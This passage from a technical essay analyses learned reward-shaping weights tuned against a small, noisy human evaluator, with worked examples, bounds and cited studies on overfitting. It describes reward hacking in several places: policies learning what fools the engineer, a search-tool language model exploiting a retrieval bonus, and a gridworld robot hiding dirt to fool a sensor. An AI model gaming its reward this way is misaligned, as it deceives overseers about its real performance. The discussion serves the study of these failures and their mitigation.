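where D is the largest error, in either direction, for any weights the outer loop could choose. Choosing by score therefore loses at most twice the largest error among the reachable policies. The loss is that large only if the evaluator underrates the best policy by D and overrates the chosen one by D. An error that is the same for every policy does no harm. If the engineer accepts ten percentage points too many patches from all of them, their ranking stays the same.

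The following invented figures compare three settings of the weights with a policy trained directly on the engineer's verdicts.

| Policy | True value V | Measured score M | Error M − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weights B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Weights C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Trained directly on the verdicts | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The outer loop picks C. The largest error among the three settings is 0.15, so the loss can be at most 0.30. The actual loss is 0.10. The designer gets a policy worse than B's but better than A's, and she overestimates how good it is. The engineer's error has affected the choice of weights, so the problem has moved to the outer objective.

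But direct training would have left the designer 0.50 worse off than B. A policy that can learn anything can learn whatever fools the engineer, while no mix of tests and style leads to that behavior here. So in this example, learning the weights moves the proxy problem to the outer objective but also makes it smaller.

The restriction to policies that some weights can reach might exclude one with a true value of 0.90. The designer's total shortfall would then be the gap in true value between that policy and B, plus the gap between B and C. Allowing fewer weight settings tends to reduce the loss from choosing by score, but it may also put better policies out of reach.

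### When the damage grows

The designer may also want to know whether the outer loop improved on the weights she would have used anyway. If those were A, the decomposition gives

V(ŵ) − V(A) = [M(ŵ) − M(A)] − [d(ŵ) − d(A)].

The real improvement is the measured improvement minus the increase in error. Going from A to C raises the score by 0.25 and the error by 0.15, so the real gain is 0.10. If the outer loop could also reach weights E, which have a true value of 0.35 and a score of 0.80, it would pick them. The score would then be 0.30 higher than with A, but the error would be 0.45 higher, so the assistant would be 0.15 worse than if the designer had not used an outer loop. Giving the outer loop more options can therefore lead it to choose worse weights, even though the best available weights are no worse than before.

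More flexible weights let the outer loop choose from a wider range of rewards. A single number per proxy can only change the balance between tests and style, but a weight z can also vary with the state and action. If the proxy f is never zero, setting z = g/f turns the product z · f into any reward g, including one that rewards exactly what fools the engineer. The free term that Gupta and colleagues added to the reward has the same effect without the division. In practice, small networks and limits on the size of the weights restrict which rewards the outer loop can produce.

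Whether the policy also trains on the evaluator's reward matters just as much. With a shaping weight of zero, BiPaRS trains the policy directly on the evaluator's reward. In the example, training could then find the policy in the last row of the table, which would win with its score of 0.90. The reduction from 0.50 to 0.10 therefore depends on keeping the verdicts out of the inner loop, which the coding assistant's designer does mainly because she has few of them.

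More outer steps can also make the problem worse. Someone who compares three settings can at worst pick the most overrated of the three, but a gradient method that takes a thousand steps can keep moving toward settings that the engineer judges less accurately, as long as her acceptance rate rises.

Even a few simple weights are risky if the proxies already reward work whose flaws the evaluator tends to miss. If the engineer reads tidy code less carefully and misses its security holes, raising the weight on style will raise her acceptance rate for the wrong reason. If she is instead swayed by confident commit messages, neither the tests nor the style score rewards the assistant for writing them, but a third proxy for clear documentation could. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. In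 an outer loop, each extra component also adds another weight that the loop can adjust.

### What no choice of weights can repair

Weights can fail even when the engineer's verdicts are perfect. Say the assistant can write five patches for some task:

| Patch | Share of tests passed | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound fix | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard-coded answers, tidy | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded answers, messy | 1.0 | 0.1 |
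| Broken, tidy | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Broken, messy | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If we plot the patches by tests and style, the four bad ones are the corners of a quadrilateral and the sound fix lies inside it. A weighted sum is always highest at a corner. So for every pair of weights, positive or negative, some bad patch has a higher weighted sum than the sound fix, unless both weights are zero and all five patches tie. Adjusting the weights in the outer loop can therefore only change which bad patch is produced. The bound on the loss still holds because it compares the chosen policy with the best policy the weights can reach, which is also bad in this case.

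The proxies in this example share a flaw, since neither penalises hard-coding. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem in a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured how much the answer overlapped with a reference answer, and another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text. The other three penalised excessive tool use, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

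At step 500, the model exactly matched the reference answer on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to around 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum output length in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma concludes that retuning the weights "moves the exact hack around" without removing it, because a wrong answer can still earn the bonus for using retrieved text and avoid the three penalties, whatever the weights. Verma infers this from the structure of the reward rather than from testing many weights. The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because correctness would dominate the sum if the weights on the other four parts were small enough. But Verma also tried rewarding correctness alone, and that run collapsed too, with the model making large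 numbers of pointless tool calls.

Verma's solution was to make the other parts count only when the answer was right. If F is the overlap with the reference answer, between 0 and 1, the new reward was

F + F · σ(F) · (the other four parts),

where σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The multiplier F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. According to Verma, this stopped the exploitation. A later run with the plain sum did not collapse but did worse than the gated version, and a gate with a constant weight did worst of the four variations on the reward's structure.

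The size of the original drop is uncertain. Two evaluations of a later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, measured its accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%, so changing the evaluation method alone can shift the result by more than seven points. The case shows how a weighted sum can fail, but it's weak evidence of how often this happens.

The gate is a shaping weight that depends on whether the answer is correct. So a more flexible weight can repair a flaw that fixed numbers cannot, even though flexibility makes the evaluator easier to exploit. The gate also needs a correctness score for every training answer. Verma had reference answers, but the coding assistant's designer has only fifty verdicts. And if almost every answer is wrong, as Verma notes, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the other parts.

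### Clean and faulty outer labels

A result on direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows exactly how errors pass from the outer objective to the policy. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, each pair labelled to show which answer is better. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) allow some training labels to be wrong and use an outer loop to learn how much each labelled pair should count. These weights apply to training examples instead of proxy rewards, but the problem has the same two levels and is simple enough to solve exactly.

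For a given pair, let η be the probability that a correct label favours the first answer, and q the probability that the training label does. Let u measure how strongly the trained model favours the first answer, relative to the model it started from. Ordinary DPO converges to u = log(q/(1 − q)), so it learns the errors in the training labels. If labels for the first answer have weight g₁ and labels for the second have weight g₂, the result becomes

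u = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₁/g₂).

The outer loop scores the model on a separate set of correct labels, and that score is best when u = log(η/(1 − η)). The outer loop can reach this value exactly because it can set g₁/g₂ freely for each pair. The weights then cancel the errors in the training labels, and the model ends up as if trained on correct ones.

If η is 0.8 and a quarter of the training labels are flipped, then q = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The odds in the training data are 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86, when they should be 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The outer loop therefore gives labels for the first answer 4/1.86 = 2.15 times as much weight as labels for the second.

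The same algebra applies when the outer labels are wrong. Suppose the training labels are perfect, so that q = η = 0.8, but the evaluator favours the first answer only 40% of the time. The best outer score requires odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67, so the outer loop sets g₁/g₂ to 0.67/4, which is one sixth. This overrides correct training data and makes the model prefer the worse answer. The objection holds in full here, because the evaluator's error passes to the policy undiminished.

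This happens because each pair has its own weights, so the outer loop can produce any set of preferences. If all pairs shared one ratio g₁/g₂, the outer loop could only shift every u by the same amount. It could not copy a mistake that the evaluator makes only about, say, patches that handle passwords.

Qu and colleagues call their theorem an "idealized recoverability statement". It assumes unlimited data and completely flexible weights. It also requires that every pair could appear in both the training set and the outer set, and that selection for either set does not depend on the correct label.

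Their experiments suggest that correct labels are not enough in practice. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels in a summarisation task and a dialogue task, and trained Llama-2-7B with two kinds of outer objective. One used correct labels, while the other used no labels and measured only whether the model's preference stayed the same after the prompt was translated from English to Chinese and back. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

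The label-free objective did better on wins minus losses in five of the six settings. With 20% of labels flipped in the summarisation task, it won 61.6% of comparisons, and the objective with correct labels won 52.8%. Qu and colleagues suggest that their small set of correct labels may not have represented the full range of preferences. The coding assistant's designer could have the same problem with fifty correct verdicts if few of them concern the patches where judgment matters most.

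The label-free objective would not help against systematic evaluator error, though. The flips in these experiments were random, and a consistency check can catch random mistakes. But a model that always prefers the longer answer will usually still prefer it after the translation, so the check will usually miss that bias.

### Potential-based shaping as a reply

A defender of learned weights might restrict the outer loop to potential-based shaping. Such shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so the restriction seems to prevent the outer loop from steering the policy towards the evaluator's errors.

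*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for language-model agents on a rubric score at the end of the task. Its guarantee is that shaping shifts every policy's expected rubric score by the same constant, so if the rubric overrates one policy compared with another, the shaped return does too. Shaping therefore preserves the optimum of the measured reward, M = V + b + e, which can differ from the optimum of V.

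This would make matters worse for the coding assistant. The inner loop would have to train on the engineer's verdicts, with tests and style only speeding it up. Its optimum would be the policy with the highest measured score among all possible policies, and better shaping would only make it reach that policy sooner. In the earlier example, that policy has a measured score of 0.90 and a true value of 0.20.

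Osei (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot on a five-by-five grid could carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover them with a rug, and a sensor counted covered cells as clean. Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reward and used potential-based shaping to guide it towards dirt and then the bin. After 500 episodes, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24. It had covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, so its true reward was 0.

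Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt or ending an episode with dirt still in hand. In this grid, the rise in the sensor score over an episode always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised actions, so the penalty measures the sensor's error exactly. The new agent had the same sensor score of 23, but it delivered two pieces and covered none. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and both agents saw only one layout, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. More importantly, Osei could write down the sensor's error because he or she had designed it, but engineers have no such formula for errors they have not noticed.

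*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applies the guarantee to language models. An outer loop learns a shaping function that helps to rank preferred answers above rejected ones. Under the paper's theorem, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That policy is optimal for a reward model trained on human preferences, so shaping would preserve the effects of any errors in that model.

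The theorem also applies only if all finished answers have the same potential, because otherwise the shaping terms do not cancel as required. But if the answers all have the same potential, shaping cannot help rank them, which is what the outer loop trains it to do.

Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on a standard test of instruction-following, compared with 84.3% for the same training algorithm without shaping. The gain may come partly from changing the objective, because Chu enforced the potential-based form only approximately and found that the small remaining bias helped.

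Learning the weights can also break the guarantee if a weight changes during an episode and the shaping term does not follow Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. An assistant could then gain a point by fixing a test while the weight is 1 and lose only half a point by breaking it again once the weight is 0.5. An outer loop that changes the weights only between episodes avoids this problem.

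Finally, the guarantee concerns the optimal policy, and training may stop well before reaching it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards a language model for varied solutions in a way that preserves the optimum, but warns that during training the model may still produce more variety in ways that hurt its performance on the task. The method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct solutions. Bahrpeyma likewise notes that a potential-based form doesn't ensure stable training, or accurate guidance in new situations the policy reaches as it changes. He recommends checking the final policy against the original task criterion. For the coding assistant, that criterion is the engineer's verdict, which has the same noise and blind spots.

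## Overfitting a small, noisy set of true rewards

An outer loop picks weights by their measured score M(w), so the noise e(w) from a small sample of verdicts can determine which weights it picks. How much harm this noise does depends on whether the designer gathers new verdicts for each outer update or reuses the same ones.

Suppose the true slope of the acceptance rate would raise the weight on tests by 0.01 per update, and the noise in ten new verdicts also shifts the weight by 0.05 in a random direction each time. After 100 updates, the slope has moved the weight by 1.0, but the noise has typically moved it by only 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, because the random shifts partly cancel. After 400 updates, the slope has moved it by 4.0 and the noise by 1.0, so the noise matters less as updates accumulate.

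If the designer reuses the same ten verdicts, the same error enters every update. If that error is −0.05, the weight moves by −0.04 each time, and longer training moves it further in the wrong direction. The outer loop then overfits, moving towards whichever weights best suit those ten verdicts. Within such a run, fixed noise has the same effect as evaluator error, and the designer can tell the two apart only by collecting new verdicts.

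Fresh verdicts help mainly because there are more of them. The first 100 updates used 1,000 fresh verdicts. A fixed set of 1,000, used in full at every update, would have an error of about 0.005 per update, which adds up to 0.5 after 100 updates, the same as with fresh verdicts. By update 400, the error from the fixed set would grow to 2.0, twice the error from fresh verdicts.

The coding assistant's designer could easily end up with a mixture of varying and fixed errors. Suppose she keeps the same fifty tasks and the engineer judges new patches for them after every update. The effects of the engineer's mood and the assistant's random choices will vary and average out, but any bias in the selection of tasks will remain. If forty of the tasks happen to involve database code, the outer loop will favour weights that suit database code.

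### The optimiser's curse

Noise can mislead a designer even if she uses each verdict only once. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

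Suppose the designer tries 50 settings of the weights, and each produces an assistant with a true acceptance rate of 0.60. The engineer judges 100 patches from each assistant, with independent errors, so the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring assistant appears to score about 0.60 + 2.25 × 0.049 = 0.71. With 400 patches from each assistant, the standard error halves and the winner appears to score about 0.655. The winner's apparent score rises slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 patches each, it would be about 0.64 for three candidates and 0.76 for 1,000.

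Every setting here is equally good, so the designer loses nothing by picking the winner, though she overestimates how good it is. If the settings do differ, she can also pick the wrong one. Suppose their true acceptance rates vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the same as the noise from 100 verdicts. On average, the winner then appears to score 0.76 but has a true rate of 0.68, while the best of the 50 has a true rate of 0.71. The noisy score therefore overstates the winner's true rate by 0.08, but the winner is still 0.08 better than a typical setting and only 0.03 worse than the best one.

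Smith and Winkler proposed the same Bayesian shrinkage that deals with regressional Goodhart. Here the true variance is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the noise variance is 0.0024, so the correction roughly halves the winner's lead and gives a score of 0.68. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis can estimate the true variance from the scores themselves, by subtracting the expected noise variance from their total variance. A 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

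All these figures assume independent errors, which would require 5,000 verdicts for 50 settings. Testing every assistant on the same tasks makes part of the error common to all of them. If the tasks are unusually easy, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. If half the noise variance is shared, the winner of 50 equally good settings appears to score 0.68 instead of 0.71. Neighbouring settings of the weights also tend to produce similar assistants, which reduces the effective number of candidates.

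### How the gap grows with tuning

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived limits on how fast this inflation can grow. They studied supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known labels. The inner loop fits the model to a training set, and the outer loop uses a separate validation set to tune the hyperparameters, which are settings held fixed in the inner loop. Shaping weights are hyperparameters in this sense, and the engineer's verdicts serve as the validation set. The generalisation gap is the expected difference between the model's error on the validation set and its error on new examples.

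If the designer fixes T candidates in advance, trains a model with each and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, then

gap ≤ s · √(log T / (2m)).

Here m is the number of validation examples and s is the range of the error measure, which is 1 when each verdict is either accept or reject. With 50 candidates and 100 verdicts, the limit is 0.14, slightly above the inflation of 0.11 in the example.

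For gradient-based tuning, Bao and colleagues used the idea of stability. Imagine replacing one validation example and running the whole procedure again. If the final model's error on any example changes by at most β on average, the gap is also at most β, because a model that hardly depends on a particular example can't have memorised it. Their limit is

β = (2cL²/m) · [1 + ((Ts / (2cL²))^κ − 1) / κ].

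T is now the number of outer updates, and c sets their size, since the learning rate at update t may be at most c/t. L is the steepest slope that the validation error can have as the hyperparameters change. The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1 and is given by

κ = c(1 − 1/m)S / (c(1 − 1/m)S + 1),

where S measures how quickly that slope can change. If L and S stay fixed, the gap grows roughly as T^κ/m.

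L and S also depend on the inner loop. Let K be the number of inner steps per outer update, η the inner learning rate and G a measure of how quickly the slope of the training error can change. L can grow as (1 + ηG)^K and S as (1 + ηG)^(2K), because every inner step can amplify a small change in the hyperparameters. The gap is then of order (1 + ηG)^(2K)/m. If ηG is 0.1, going from 10 to 20 inner steps raises the numerator from 6.7 to 45. Bao and colleagues constructed an example where L does grow exponentially with K. But if the training error is convex (it has a single valley), the gap grows only as K², and if the valley is also steeply curved everywhere, the gap stops growing with K.

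The gap can therefore grow much faster with the number of gradient updates than with the number of fixed candidates, T, for which the limit grows only as √(log T). But the gradient limit shrinks as 1/m, faster than 1/√m, so additional labels reduce it more. Random search also becomes impractical when there are many hyperparameters. Bao and colleagues showed that with d hyperparameters, each between 0 and 1, the best of T random settings has an expected validation error within L√d / T^(1/d) of the lowest possible. Halving this margin takes four times as many settings when d = 2 and 1,024 times as many when d = 10.

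In *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022), Ding, Lei and colleagues argued that this proof has technical flaws because it treats the trained model as independent of the hyperparameters. The criticism looks doubtful, since the proof does account for that dependence when it limits L and S. A more useful objection is that Bao and colleagues restart the inner model before each outer update, whereas BiPaRS and many other methods carry the policy over. For that case, Ding and colleagues found a gap of order K^(1−κ)·T^κ/m, with κ = Kcl/(Kcl + 1), where l measures how quickly the slopes of the two loss functions can change. (Their paper swaps T and K.) If cl = 1 and there are 100 outer updates, the numerator is 10 with one inner step per update and about 81 with ten. Here too, more tuning on the same labels allows more overfitting.

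All of these results are upper limits. They show what can't happen on average, and the actual gap may be far smaller.

### Overfitting in experiments

Bao and colleagues tested their predictions on two image tasks. The first used 100 kinds of handwritten character from the Omniglot dataset, with 500 training images, 100 validation images and 1,000 test images. The outer loop tuned about 200,000 parameters that converted each image into features, and the inner loop trained a small network on those features. With 256 inner steps per outer update, the model eventually overfitted, and its test error rose while its validation error kept falling. With one inner step, it underfitted.

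The other task is closer to learning shaping weights, because the outer loop had to limit the damage from a bad training signal. It used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 2,000 training images, 200 validation images and 1,000 test images. Each training label had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the outer loop learned how much each training image should count. Large numbers of inner steps and outer updates again led to overfitting. When Bao and colleagues cut the inner learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1, overfitting did not appear until 1,024 inner steps. This fits the formula, in which a smaller η allows a larger K.

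Random search didn't overfit in either task, but its validation error was clearly higher. On Omniglot it barely improved after trying up to 10,000 settings. In another experiment, with four hyperparameters, ten training examples and two validation examples, random search and gradient tuning reached similar validation errors, but gradient tuning overfitted much more and did worse on the test data. So a designer with almost no labels can overfit even when there are few weights to learn.

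Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) report a more extreme case in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. They gave every parameter of an image classifier its own weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameter towards zero. For one network, the outer loop tuned more than 50 million of these penalties on 50 validation images. The network classified all 50 training images and all 50 validation images correctly, but its test accuracy was significantly lower. Lorraine and colleagues meant this to demonstrate their optimiser's power, but it also shows that an outer loop can fit a small validation set perfectly without learning the task.

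Their method did improve test results with more data. Comparing validation gains with test gains shows how much of each improvement was real. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| What the outer loop tuned | Gain on validation data | Gain on test data | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 settings of a language model, compared with no tuning | 6.50 points of perplexity | 5.51 | 85% |
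| About 1.7 million settings, compared with the 7 | 1.04 points of perplexity | 0.26 | 25% |
| 6,659 numbers in a network that alters training images, compared with no tuning | 2.6 points of accuracy | 2.0 | 77% |

The first seven settings brought most of the benefit. Tuning the other 1.7 million helped a little more, but only about 25% of the apparent gain held up on the test data. That 25% is rough, because the difference of 0.26 is small enough that chance could explain it. In another experiment, Lorraine and colleagues found that setting aside the usual 10% of the data for validation worked well for a model with one hyperparameter, but a model with a separate hyperparameter for each parameter needed a larger share.

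### Test sets that many people reuse

Reusing the same labels can cause overfitting even when there are thousands of them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a holdout set for checking results. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. The classifier then predicted each label by a vote among the 500 kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set. It was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set.

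If the analyst had fixed 10,000 classifiers in advance and picked the best, the selection limit would have capped the inflation at about two percentage points. The actual inflation was 13 points, because the analyst used the holdout set to check thousands of attributes and then combined the results into one classifier. A meta-gradient combines information in a similar way, since every update adds a little more information from the same verdicts.

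In practice, people often overfit reused test sets less than this suggests. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. An attacker can quickly inflate a score by submitting predictions designed to extract the hidden labels. But in the real competition they examined, contestants overfitted very little, and the leaderboard's errors were mostly within the range expected from chance.

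Larger studies in 2019 had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) compared public and final rankings from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting on the old test set.

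This is good evidence that reuse by itself doesn't ruin a test set. But ImageNet's standard test set contains 50,000 images, and its users mostly tried sensible models that resembled one another. An outer loop that follows the gradient of fifty verdicts has a thousandth as many labels and searches directly for a higher score, which makes it much closer to the small experiments by Bao, Lorraine and their colleagues.

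### From labelled images to policies

All of this evidence comes from supervised learning, where a label such as "seven" on a picture of a digit stays valid whatever the model does after the hyperparameters change. The engineer's verdicts, however, go out of date once the assistant starts writing different patches.

The optimiser's curse and the limit for a fixed number of candidates still apply to policies, as long as each score is an average of independent verdicts that weren't used to train the policies. The formulas for gradient tuning don't transfer directly, because they require a fixed validation set and a smooth error that the outer loop can differentiate. Reinforcement learning usually has to estimate the gradient from sampled behaviour, which adds more noise. The formulas' qualitative lesson probably applies wherever the designer reuses true rewards, but the size of the gap for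 shaping weights is unknown. The robot experiments by Hu, Gupta, Xie and their colleagues don't show how large it is, because their true rewards contained no noise.

A designer can reuse her evaluator's work in several ways. The engineer might write hidden tests for fifty tasks, which any future assistant can attempt. These tests would work much like a labelled validation set, so the supervised results apply most directly to them. Or the designer might train a model to predict the engineer's verdicts. Noise in those verdicts then becomes a fixed error in the model, which an outer loop can exploit like any other evaluator error.

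She could also keep the old verdicts and reweight them. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write a stored patch, that patch's verdict counts double. The estimated acceptance rate is the average of rᵢ · π_new(i)/π_old(i) over the stored patches, where rᵢ is 1 for an accepted patch and 0 for a rejected one, and the π terms are the probabilities of writing patch i. This estimate is correct on average for a new policy chosen without looking at the verdicts.

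An outer loop can exploit the formula by making the accepted patches more likely. Suppose the engineer accepted 30 of 50 patches. A policy that is twice as likely to write each of those 30 gets an estimated acceptance rate of 1.2, although a real rate can't exceed 1. The policy may have learned nothing beyond those patches. Dividing by the sum of the probability ratios instead of by 50 would keep the estimate from exceeding 1, but the outer loop could still raise it by favouring the same patches.

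### Fewer weights, penalties and early stopping

The simplest protection is to learn fewer weights. Suppose each weight can take 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two weights then have 441 possible settings, and the selection limit guarantees an expected inflation of at most 0.1 with about 300 verdicts per setting, or one fixed set of 300 that applies to every policy. With fifty verdicts, the limit is 0.25. The number of verdicts needed to keep the limit at 0.1 grows by about 150 per weight, so a weight function with 200 parameters, about the size of the one Hu and colleagues used on cartpole, needs about 30,000.

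Because this calculation allows for the luckiest setting, it covers any search method, including gradient steps. But it holds only if the final policy depends on the final weights alone. If the policy carries over from one outer update to the next, it also depends on all the earlier weights, and there are far more than 441 possible outcomes. The designer can avoid this by training a new policy from scratch with the final weights, as Hu and colleagues did in one of their cartpole experiments.

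A penalty lets the outer loop keep many weights but discourages large changes to them. Bao and colleagues added weight decay to the hyperparameters in the outer loop or to the model's parameters in the inner loop. In theory, the outer penalty lowers κ and the inner penalty lowers L and S. Each penalty reduced overfitting in most of their experiments, and neither was better overall. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and one run with a strong penalty may have become unstable.

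The improvement required another set of labels, as large as the validation set, which they used to choose the strength of these penalties. A designer with fifty verdicts would have to set some of them aside to choose the strength, or guess it. Her penalty should also pull the weights towards the values she would have chosen by hand rather than towards zero, because weights of zero would leave the coding assistant with no reward.

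Early stopping limits T, the number of outer updates. It is hard to know when to stop because the validation score keeps improving after overfitting begins. The designer can fix the number of updates in advance or watch the score on separate verdicts. If she picks the checkpoint that scores best on those verdicts, the optimiser's curse inflates that score too, though typically by much less, since she is choosing among only a few checkpoints.

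### Pessimistic tuning

A small training set can leave many models equally good in the inner loop. Standard tuning may then keep whichever of them happens to do best on the validation set. Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, judged each setting by the worst of these models instead. For shaping weights, the rule would be

maximise over w: the lowest M(π) among the policies π that are optimal for w.

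With a style weight of zero, clear and unreadable code can tie. When they do, this rule scores that weight by the engineer's verdicts on the unreadable code, which pushes the outer loop toward giving style some weight.

Apaydin Ustun and colleagues trained linear classifiers on medical records of breast cancer and diabetes. With five training and ten validation examples from the cancer data, standard tuning was hardly better than guessing on average over ten random splits, and pessimistic tuning was significantly more accurate. The advantage disappeared with more than about 50 examples in total, because the inner problem then had only one solution, the same for both methods.

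Pessimism protects against lucky choices among tied models, but it doesn't remove noise from the validation labels. The coding assistant's inner loop has plenty of data, so pessimism would help only if policies that tie on the proxies differ in important ways. It would also take a lot of the engineer's time, since they would have to judge several tied policies for each setting to find the worst.

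### Revealing less about the labels

The remaining methods let a designer reuse a fixed set of labels but limit what each use reveals. A search that learns only the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the labels can end in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, however it chooses the questions. Putting T = 1,024 into the selection limit gives a possible inflation of 0.26 with 50 labels and 0.09 with 400. Dwork and colleagues developed a more general form of this argument.

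They also designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. For the coding assistant, it would work as follows on a set of tasks with stored checks:

1. The designer submits a policy along with an estimate of its score from other data.
2. The algorithm compares the estimate with the policy's score on the holdout set, after adding some random noise to the comparison.
3. If the two are close, it returns the designer's own estimate, so she learns only that the estimate was about right.
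4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported the classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of 0.04. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the estimates are badly wrong. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this restriction as Thresholdout's main limit, because the number of bad estimates it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size.

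The formal guarantee requires far more labels than a small set contains. Suppose the designer wants answers accurate to within 0.1 for 50 policies, with 95% confidence. If she fixes the policies in advance, she needs 380 labels by a standard calculation. Under the same requirements, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.3 million, even with the smallest possible budget. The theorem's constants are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiments, but they still had 10,000 holdout labels.

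Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best score so far is 0.60 and the margin is 0.05. If a policy scores 0.64, the Ladder returns 0.60, and the designer learns only that the policy wasn't clearly better. If a policy scores 0.66, the Ladder returns 0.65, because it also rounds the result. A search therefore can't exploit small random differences between policies.

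With n labels and k submissions, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee less than order (log k / n)^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the Ladder's limit for 50 submissions is 0.43 with 50 labels and 0.09 with 5,000. This limit assumes that one Ladder records the whole search. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a contestant uses several accounts, the number of labels needed to maintain the protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A designer who starts a new Ladder each time she restarts her search, but keeps the same labels, would have the same problem.

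The Ladder suits methods that compare finished policies, such as the random restarts in MORSE or the reward formulas in DERL. It doesn't suit meta-gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights affects the score. Adding enough random noise to each meta-gradient to hide the influence of any single verdict could help, since Dwork and colleagues show that procedures with this property, known as differential privacy, also resist overfitting. But with only fifty verdicts, each verdict has so much influence that the noise would probably obscure the meta-gradient.

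## Weights fitted to one learner, one environment or a short horizon

Even if the engineer could judge every patch without error, the designer would still be measuring acceptance for one base model, one training algorithm, one set of software projects and a limited amount of training. The outer loop finds weights that work under those conditions, and they may work badly with a newer model or on other projects.

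Let V(w; c) be the true value of the policy that weights w produce under conditions c. An outer loop that tunes under c₀ maximises V(w; c₀), but the designer may care about V(w; c₁). The difference between the two acts like the measurement error d(w), so by the same bound, choosing weights by their results under c₀ loses at most twice the largest difference.

### One reward function, several learners

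Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for hand-tuned rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

They use the term "learning context" for an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment taken together. Let M(r, D) be the average task performance of policies trained with reward function r in a set of contexts D. By their definition, r₁ overfits a small set D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ for which

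M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider distribution that D₁ came from. This is the usual definition of overfitting, with reward functions in place of models and learning contexts in place of examples. A designer who tunes with one model and one algorithm is therefore fitting her weights to a single example.

Booth and colleagues' test environment, Hungry Thirsty, was a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues. An episode lasted 200 steps, and performance was again the number of steps without hunger. The reward depended only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers defined it, written in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. Each number took one of nine values from −1 to 1. Removing reward functions that obviously favoured drinking over eating left 5,196.

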